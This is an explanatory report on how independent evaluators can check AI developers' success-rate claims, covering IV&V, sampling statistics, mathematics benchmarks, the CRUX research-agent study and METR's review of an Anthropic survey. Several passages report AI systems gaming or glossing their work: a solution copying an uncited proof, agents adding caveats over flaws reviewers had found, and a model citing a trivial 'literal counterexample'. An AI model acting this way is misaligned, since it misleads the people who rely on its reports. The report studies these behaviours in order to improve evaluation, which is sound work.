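Engineers also separate the people who test critical software from the people who write it, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The standard for this work, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

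NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement for the agency's own projects, spells out the three conditions:

- **Technical independence:** the reviewers took no part in developing the software.
- **Managerial independence:** they report to different managers, and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when.
- **Financial independence:** the development organisation doesn't control their budget.

NASA requires such a review for all human spaceflight projects, for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and for some cheaper ones with valuable payloads. A project that qualifies but receives no central funding for the review must pay for it itself or get a formal waiver. The reviewers can't work for a company associated with the developer.

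The evidence that IV&V works comes largely from the people who do it. NASA reports that reviewers found problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although some of the agency's best engineers had worked on it. This shows that outsiders can find faults that experts miss, but not how many they find or how much the reviews cost. IV&V is also supposed to withstand pressure from schedules and budgets, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut back on it just when they need more of it.

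An AI developer's evaluation team could meet the technical condition if its members didn't help build the model. The other two conditions would be much harder to meet, because the team and the model's builders ultimately share the same management and source of money.

### The Pentagon's test office

The US military similarly separates developmental testing, which checks a weapon against its technical specifications, from operational testing. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing is meant to find out whether the weapon will be useful in combat. METR found a comparable difference in software when it asked maintainers to review code that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

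In 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress did so after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

The office published unclassified annual reports on how weapons performed when independent testers examined them. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the reports from the office's website, so outsiders can no longer use the site to check how often systems fall short at this stage.

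A year earlier, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, saying that a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025)). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026 (GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026)). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

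These figures don't show that worse weapons reached the troops. The letter quotes GAO's warning that the cuts raised the risk of "undocumented shortfalls", meaning a weapon could have weaknesses that no one had recorded. GAO also found that the remaining staff had to cover areas outside their expertise. For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, because the order had ended support from the contractor that managed it.

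The office's legal independence didn't protect it, because the head of the department whose weapons it checks could cut its staff and budget. An outside evaluator of AI models would be in the same position if the developer paid for its work or held the only copy of the records.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Musa could list everything that Fone Follower did, but a coding agent takes requests in ordinary language. Two requests to fix a crash may differ enormously in difficulty, and no list of task types will capture these differences well.

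A developer with records of real sessions can avoid the problem by sampling sessions at random, which requires no list, but the result applies only to the work of that developer's users.

The profile also changes faster than it does for a telephone service, because users learn what they can delegate. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled in six months. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, if a system had passed tests that matched the earlier use, doubling one kind of task's share would at most double the bound on the system's failure probability. An entirely new kind of task is a bigger problem. If it makes up 10% of use and no test covers it, the system could fail on all of it, so even a perfect record on the other tasks can't bring the bound below 10%.

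Agents are also less consistent than the software these methods were designed for. Butler and Finelli treated a program as either right or wrong on a given input, whereas an agent may fix a bug on Monday and fail on the same bug on Tuesday. Random sampling accounts for this variation because each session counts as a separate demand, but a fixed benchmark must be run repeatedly to measure it.

The lack of a sure test of correctness is harder to overcome. Research on self-driving cars offers a partial remedy when assessors don't know exactly what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates confidence in the software under every combination of failure types that fits the evidence, then uses the lowest result. A developer could treat disputed sessions similarly, by reporting the success rate both with all of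 them counted as failures and with all of them counted as successes, but this works only if someone has noticed that the verdict is in doubt.

### How well does a sample of agent tasks work?

Random sampling works for agents about as well as theory predicts. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) took published results for ten agent benchmarks, each with between 12 and 101 agents. They selected part of each benchmark by various methods and compared each agent's success rate on the selected tasks with its rate on the full set.

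The table shows the results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The figures are medians across 13 agents.

| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Error in the success rate (points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 27 |
| Spread across categories of task | 1.8 | 29 |
| Closest to a 50% success rate among other agents | 12.6 | 40 |
| Hardest, according to a model that rated several aspects of difficulty | 25.8 | 53 |

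Testing on the hardest tasks revealed almost twice as many failures as testing on a random sample, which helps engineers improve an agent, but it gave a very poor estimate of the success rate. A developer that builds a test collection to find weaknesses therefore shouldn't report its pass rate as the success rate in actual use. Likewise, a collection built to estimate that rate is less suited to finding weaknesses.

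Spreading the tasks across categories did best here and had the best average rank over all ten benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the categories combined features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it included an error trace. The method takes one task from each category in turn, whatever the category's size, whereas Musa's rule gives each category a proportional share. This may be why it was off by 13.8 points on a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 4.2 for random selection. It also picks the same tasks for every agent, so a lucky or unlucky selection affects every agent's result on that benchmark. Random sampling is safer for a developer that can't check its estimate against the full set.

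Small samples were much less accurate. A random selection of 10 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service benchmark typically gave a score that was off by almost 11 points. On the larger sets, sampling saved considerable money. Testing GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, spread across categories, cost $47 instead of $225 and came within a point of the full score.

Asgari and colleagues measured only how well a sample matched its benchmark. If the benchmark doesn't resemble real use, a sample that matches it perfectly won't either.

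## What can outsiders test when the developer's tasks are private?

When a developer's tasks are private, outsiders can still check how precise the published success rate is and whether it is arithmetically possible. Those with access to the model can also test it on new tasks of a similar kind. They can't rerun the original tasks or draw a sample from them.

### Checks that need only the published text

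The most useful fact to ask for is the number of tasks. If a developer reports 80% and means 8 tasks out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If it means 80 out of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. These figures come from the Wilson interval, which works for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The usual margin of error, *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unsuitable because it would put the upper limit for 8 successes in 10 tasks at 105%. Both formulas assume that the tasks are an independent random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger if the developer chose them.

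The number of tasks also limits which percentages can occur. On 50 tasks, each run once and marked pass or fail, every success adds 2 percentage points, so only even percentages are possible. A reported 77% must be an average over several runs, include partial credit or come from a different number of tasks, such as 37 out of 48. Psychologists use the same arithmetic, which they call the GRIM test, to find published averages that the stated number of participants couldn't have produced.

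Epoch AI's comparison includes seven developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test with 198 questions. Only Google's 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro matches a whole number of correct answers, 171. OpenAI's 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, falls between 169 correct answers (85.4%) and 170 (85.9%). The other six developers probably ran the test several times and reported the average, which is a common and legitimate practice for short tests. Readers can use the mismatch as a reason to ask how many runs there were.

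The arithmetic can also support a developer's account. When Anthropic marked three more of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp answers wrong, the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Those percentages match 1,063 and 1,060 correct answers out of the benchmark's 1,266 questions.

With 100 or more tasks, however, every whole percentage is possible. Anthropic's 76% can't have come from 10 or 20 sessions, but it could have come from 17, 25 or any number above 99. For these checks to work, a report has to state:

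- how many tasks the model attempted and how many the developer left out;
- how many times the model ran each task, and how the developer combined the runs;
- whether a task could earn partial credit;
- the number of successes, separately for each tier of difficulty that has its own rate;
- whether some tasks are near-copies of each other.

Reports on open-ended work often leave out even more basic evidence. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. (With a total of 24, those percentages can only mean 20 systems and 9.)

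### Unpublished mathematics problems

Mathematics suits outside tests because researchers often prove a result months before they publish it. In the meantime, the problem has a known answer that no model can have seen. A group of mathematicians has used such problems in a project called First Proof, with three rounds of ten problems in 2026.

For the first round, in February, the organisers posted the problems with encrypted answers and gave everyone a week to solve them. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, says the project covers only the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question is already clear. The organisers set no rules on human help and did not grade the results. Scientific American reported that most submissions appeared to be "very convincing nonsense".

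OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. It initially thought its solution to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still gave at least five of its proofs a high chance of being correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six problems, according to expert reviews reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

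The success rate of five out of ten reflects the combined work of the model and OpenAI's staff. Staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts by hand. The model was also still in training, so different versions solved different problems. OpenAI disclosed all of this and said the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

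The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe giving four AI systems the same ten problems, with 24 hours and no human interaction. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses built by university teams. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two referees.

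Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. But what should count as a pass wasn't obvious even to specialist referees, some of whom asked how to tell minor revisions, which passed, from major revisions, which didn't. The organisers told them to choose "minor" if they would trust a specialist to fix the error without checking the correction themselves. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best system's score as "six or seven".

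A solution could also pass with faults that a journal would not accept. Several systems solved problem 2 by adapting an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. One copied parts of his argument almost line by line, including his labels, and never cited him. Referees said a journal would probably have rejected this solution immediately, but the organisers had told them not to fail correct mathematics for bad citations.

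The choice of problems probably made the test harder than ordinary research work. Before the round, contributors tried their problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the final ten. They dropped two other problems because the answer followed quickly from published work. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, which a researcher can't count on when starting work.

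In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports the best results, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals.

| System | Problems solved out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a university harness that uses GPT-6 Astra and other models | 9 | 60–98% |
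| GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt | 7 | 40–89% |
| MerLean, a harness that uses OpenAI's models | 4 | 17–69% |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 11–60% |
| Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 | 0–28% |

Chance could explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil, but the gap between Astra and the open-weight system is too large for that. First Proof also reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in June. Each round has ten problems, and they are different each time, so a rise of two could easily be luck.

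This round introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. Siege declined to answer five problems. It solved 30% of the problems it received and 60% of those it answered, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure as its success rate.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof an independent assessment, although the project has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abouzaid and colleagues say the project doesn't use the donations to pay the editors or directors. Readers can check the scores themselves, because First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the code.

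### Publishing the failures as well

Developers more often announce the open problems their models have solved, without saying how many the models tried. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao objects to this kind of evidence because outsiders don't know the number of attempts, the cost or how much mathematicians guided the model, and because part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

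Google DeepMind avoided the worst of these faults with its system AlphaProof Nexus. It ran the system on all 353 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The system resolved nine, or 2.5%. Using the whole collection kept DeepMind from selecting easy problems, and having a program check the proofs ruled out lenient grading.

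The nine statements behind the 2.5% belong to only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes weaker or stronger variants. Adamczewski and Bloom found that four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. A fifth now counts as solved, though one part depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remain open. Bloom was well placed to check because he runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and he could do so because DeepMind had reported which statements its system resolved.

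An earlier DeepMind project shows that a list of open problems can also be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the project screened 700 Erdős conjectures marked as open and addressed 13. Five had apparently new solutions, and for the other eight the system found answers that were already published. At least eight of the 700 therefore weren't open, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for solving open problems.

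Publishing the whole task set lets others try the same tasks. DeepMind had also tested AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures about number sequences and reported 44 solutions (9%). *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that the public files contain only 38 of the proofs. It then gave the same conjectures to three general-purpose models, with a $50 limit per conjecture, and they resolved 22–30%. DeepMind's rate fairly described its own system but understated what AI could do a few months later.

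When OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, it also disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which makes the success rate about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for full solutions is nearer 6%. Within days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model usually had.

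Outsiders can also choose their own set of tasks and count how many the models solve. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random, took one conjecture from each and gave the conjectures to OpenAI's models. If a model left a conjecture unresolved, a stronger model received the earlier attempts and tried again. After three passes, the models had proposed answers to 62.5% of the conjectures, with 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A model judge accepted 84% of these answers.

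Because the sample was random, 62.5% is a better estimate for recent conjectures than any list of breakthroughs, and its margin of error is only about 7 points. But no experts checked the answers, and some relied on careless wording in the conjectures. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs by citing a graph with a single point, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who wrote such conjectures had probably meant to exclude trivial cases. Jenne and colleagues therefore don't treat the accepted answers as a count of solved problems.

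Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom selected from among the hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which may have lowered the scores, because a model could find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

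| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Rate | Who or what checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof's third round (GPT-6 Astra) | 10 | 7 | 70% | Specialist referees |
| Random recent conjectures (OpenAI's models) | 200 | about 105 | 53% | Model judge |
| Open problems posed by OpenAI (OpenAI's model) | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9% | Lean for 42% of the problems |
| Erdős statements available in Lean (AlphaProof Nexus) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Lean |
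| Hardest Erdős problems (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean |

These rates, all for AI systems working on research mathematics in 2026, range from 2.5% to 70%. GPT-6 Astra alone has rates of both 3% and 70%. "Open-ended coding tasks" is at least as broad a category as "research mathematics", so success rates within it could vary just as widely, and a single rate for an undisclosed set of tasks would not show that variation.

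### Six days on an open research question

Some researchers test agents on work that doesn't come with a precise statement, as a mathematics problem does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The evaluators give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People may step in when an incidental obstacle blocks the agent, and the evaluators study the record of its work instead of calculating an average score.

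The CRUX project began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had responded.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes CRUX's next experiment, which used a method the researchers call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that wasn't yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

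They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper studied how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was given before. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

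The agent in both runs was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each run had six days, $3,000 in credits for the model, further credits for experiments, its own computer and web access. The goal was a paper good enough for a top conference.

Both papers were clear rejections. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the tables paper got 1. The graders found the experiments poorly justified and the writing almost impossible to follow. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. One grader called that conclusion "a huge leap".

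The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, and they found a few minor results interesting.

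The agents made poor decisions when those ideas met problems. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Both stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent, and both exceeded the page limit.

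Some of the team expected different results. Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering, 9 thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but they didn't.

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The new agent used real data, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But the new agent's experiments were also too small, and it made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

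### How much the CRUX result says about developers' claims

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. It covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The organisers chose the papers, designed the test and interpreted the logs, and some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The organisers published the reviews and predictions and invited other experts to judge the work, but one project's paper and detailed logs had to stay private.

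The study also had no human baseline. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Conference reviewing is at least as inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments suggesting that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A score of 1 or 2 out of 6 from a confident expert is probably not just bad luck, but we can't tell how harsh these graders were without human papers graded in the same way.

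Kirgis and colleagues mention Anthropic's rising success rate on open-ended sessions as one reason to study such work. Their own result doesn't contradict that rate, because the same model could do well at the engineers' tasks and fail at the CRUX agents' task. Anthropic's engineers could help along the way and needed only a usable result, whereas the CRUX agents worked alone for days and had to produce something new enough for a top conference.

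The study does weaken the broader inference from the 76% that a model that succeeds on most "open-ended" tasks can run a research project. Anthropic's published example involved a crash, and the CRUX agents were also good at fixing things that were visibly broken. They failed at deciding whether a line of research was worth pursuing, a skill that fixing a crash hardly tests.

The result also may not hold for later models. Claude Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model even at the time of the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They planned to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models.

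### What a handful of long tasks can show

Two failures in two attempts give a Wilson interval of 0% to 66% for the success rate. Even if agents succeeded on 76% of projects like these, both attempts would fail about 6% of the time. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 96 projects. At $3,000 per project, the model credits would cost almost $290,000. Each project would also need experts on its exact question who could spend days on a review.

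Testing enough problems also takes time. First Proof tests ten problems about every four months, so reaching 100 would take about three years. Pooling the rounds wouldn't give a precise success rate for any one model, because developers replace their models between rounds.

A small study can still show that something is possible. If an agent gets a single app into the App Store, that proves it can be done, which is useful for Apple to know even if the usual success rate is 20%. Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations mainly as early warnings of this kind, because an ability that is rare and expensive today may soon be common. But evaluators must report every attempt, or readers will overestimate how reliable the agent is.

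Failures are harder to interpret, because the harness, the instructions or the budget may have caused them. OpenClaw's bug forced 14 resets in the tables project and five in the personas project, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. But both agents failed in much the same way despite the different number of resets, and the agent in Codex made most of the same mistakes without that bug. Poor research judgement is therefore a more likely cause than the software. Readers could not infer this from the success rate of zero out of two without the detailed record.

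## What can an independent evaluator check with the developer's cooperation?

A cooperative developer can let an evaluator test the model on secret tasks, read the sessions behind a success rate and question the staff who produced it. No single check covers the choice of tasks, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the scoring, so the kind of access the developer gives matters. The table starts with the check that needs the least access and ends with techniques that would let outsiders verify a result without seeing the model.

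| Check | What the developer provides | Which choices it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Use of the model | None of the developer's, because the evaluator makes all four |
| Audited self-reporting | Settings, code and results of each run | Attempts and scoring, under shared rules for tasks and success |
| Blind re-grading | Complete session logs | Scoring, the definition of success and exclusions |
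| Review of internal evidence | Unpublished results and answers from staff | Potentially all four |
| Secure hardware or cryptographic proof | A run that outsiders can verify | Which model ran, and the calculation of the score |

### Private test sets

An evaluator who can only use the model can still give it tasks the developer has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, does this for its verified scores. It picks the tasks, sets the rules and scores the results, so a developer can't make those choices in its own favour.

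The tasks are hard to keep secret because a commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send the tasks there. The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, calls the tasks "semi-private" for this reason and says that some may leak over time. The foundation requires developers not to store the tasks and releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also compares scores on the secret and public tasks, since a shrinking gap may indicate a leak.

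*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days. The refusal protected the tasks, but it also meant that a developer's data policy was enough to prevent an independent score.

The foundation runs each test only once, at a cost of up to $10,000. This prevents anyone from picking the best of several runs, but chance can raise or lower the published score.

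Some of the foundation's donors are AI developers. The foundation names these developers publicly, gives them no say over tests or publication, and bars staff with a personal interest in a developer from decisions about that developer's results. A panel of academics reviews this policy but not the individual scores.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows what can go wrong when a developer sponsors a benchmark used to test its own models. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still being prepared at the time. For that set, it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI can publish any model's score, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

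Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying, and didn't announce the partnership until OpenAI presented its o3 model's score in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch AI's associate director apologised. Epoch AI said its contract would have allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

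None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The 50 withheld solutions offer a way to check, because a model that had learned the other 250 solutions should do worse on those 50 problems. But if a model solves about 25% of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to correct. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors.

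A private test also doesn't check the developer's own figure, since a lower score may only mean that the evaluator's tasks are harder.

### Rules from the computer industry

Computer makers have published performance results for their own products for decades, and several industry bodies have written rules for these tests. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) covers databases, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) covers processors, among other things. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. In all three, the company usually runs the test itself, but with the same tasks and rules as its competitors.

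The rules of the SPEC and MLPerf benchmarks settle many details that AI developers decide for themselves. For the "base" score on SPEC's processor benchmark, a company must use the same compiler settings for all programs written in the same language. For the optional "peak" score, it may tune each program separately, so readers can compare the two scores to see how much the tuning adds. MLPerf's training benchmark requires several runs, drops the fastest and the slowest, and averages the rest, so a single lucky run doesn't count toward the result.

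Other people then check the result. A TPC-certified auditor must approve a database result before publication, and TPC's members have 60 days to challenge it. SPEC's members review results before they appear on its website. The companies in an MLPerf round, many of them direct rivals, examine each other's submissions. Rivals are useful reviewers because they know how results can be inflated and have a reason to look for it.

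Companies have still found ways around the rules. In 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise its TPC results. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which didn't mention such features at the time. TPC then banned such features. In early 2024, SPEC invalidated more than 2,600 published results for systems with Intel processors after finding that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one of the benchmark's programs to make it run faster. Those results had all passed review, but SPEC could identify them because companies had to disclose which compiler they used.

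AI developers could adopt similar rules for the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the treatment of failed runs. A right to challenge results would be less useful for open-ended tasks. Rivals can check a speed test by rerunning it on the same hardware, but they couldn't repeat a debugging session that took place at Anthropic last month, and Anthropic would be unlikely to show them the transcript. An independent auditor would have to check those results.

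### Re-grading a sample of sessions

To check a figure such as Anthropic's 76%, an evaluator needs the sessions themselves. She can draw a random sample and have experts grade each session without seeing the model judge's verdict. For a rate near 76%, the number of sessions needed for a margin of error of 5 points is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 280

At an hour per session, this would take one expert about seven weeks. A margin of 3 points would require about 780 sessions. Having two experts grade at least some of the sessions would also help, by showing how often they disagree.

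The evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same expert grades by combining them with the judge's verdicts on all the other sessions. Suppose the judge has graded many thousands of sessions and passed 76% of them, and her sample contains 213 that it passed and 67 that it failed. If the experts overturn 10% of the verdicts in each group, the corrected success rate is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1, or about 71%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 using the experts' grades alone.

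The evaluator has to draw the sample of sessions herself, because a developer could leave out embarrassing ones, and even an honest developer might hold back sessions with confidential code, which may be unusually hard. She also has to check that the list of sessions is complete, for example by comparing it with records of computing use.

The evaluator also needs the sessions that the developer excluded. Suppose a tier has 1,000 sessions and the developer dropped 100 because they had no clear goal. A 76% success rate on the other 900 means 684 successes, so the rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 68% to 78%. If the evaluator grades 50 of the dropped sessions and finds 10 successes, her best estimate for all 1,000 is about 70%.

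A session can also be missing from a difficulty tier because the developer's software put it in another one. If the software rates difficulty from the whole transcript, the outcome may affect the rating. The evaluator should therefore sample sessions from every tier and have experts sort them using only the information available at the start of each session.

Re-grading also tests the definition of success if the experts apply more than one definition. With access to the company's code history, they could count how many fixes were still in use a month later. But re-grading can't correct for the engineers' choice of which problems to give Claude. To do that, the evaluator would have to look at the work the engineers kept for themselves, perhaps by taking a random sample from the company's list of open bugs.

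### METR's review of a staff survey

Evaluators have examined some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument.

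The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. But five of them had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. It wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

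METR began its official review on March 6. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. METR could also put questions to staff in a shared chat channel. It found problems that readers of the report couldn't have seen:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
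- The survey told employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- One of the five employees never directly answered the question. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had miscounted this missing answer as a negative one.

Following up only the worrying answers is the same mistake as rechecking only a model's failures. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately. In its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had sped up their work, although it had slowed them down.

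METR objected more broadly that the survey's threshold was in the wrong place. AI could speed up research enormously, and create the risks that worried Anthropic, while people still chose the direction of the work.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model rather than the survey, and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

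Anthropic agreed to say that one employee hadn't answered, so METR removed that criticism from an updated version of its review and published both versions. The miscount didn't affect the conclusion, but the review shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from the exact questions and the raw answers. For the 76% figure, the equivalents are the judge's instructions and its individual verdicts, so a review should start with those.

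### Proof without access

Sometimes neither side wants to hand over its secrets. ARC Prize wouldn't send its tasks to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic wouldn't give ARC Prize a copy of its model. Secure hardware may solve this. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The evaluator loads the encrypted tasks into it, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The processor runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the software and model files. Both sides can then verify what ran without seeing each other's secrets.

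A zero-knowledge proof achieves something similar with mathematics. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. After the test, the developer produces a proof that a model with this hash gave these answers, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method isn't yet practical for a large model that works on a task for hours.

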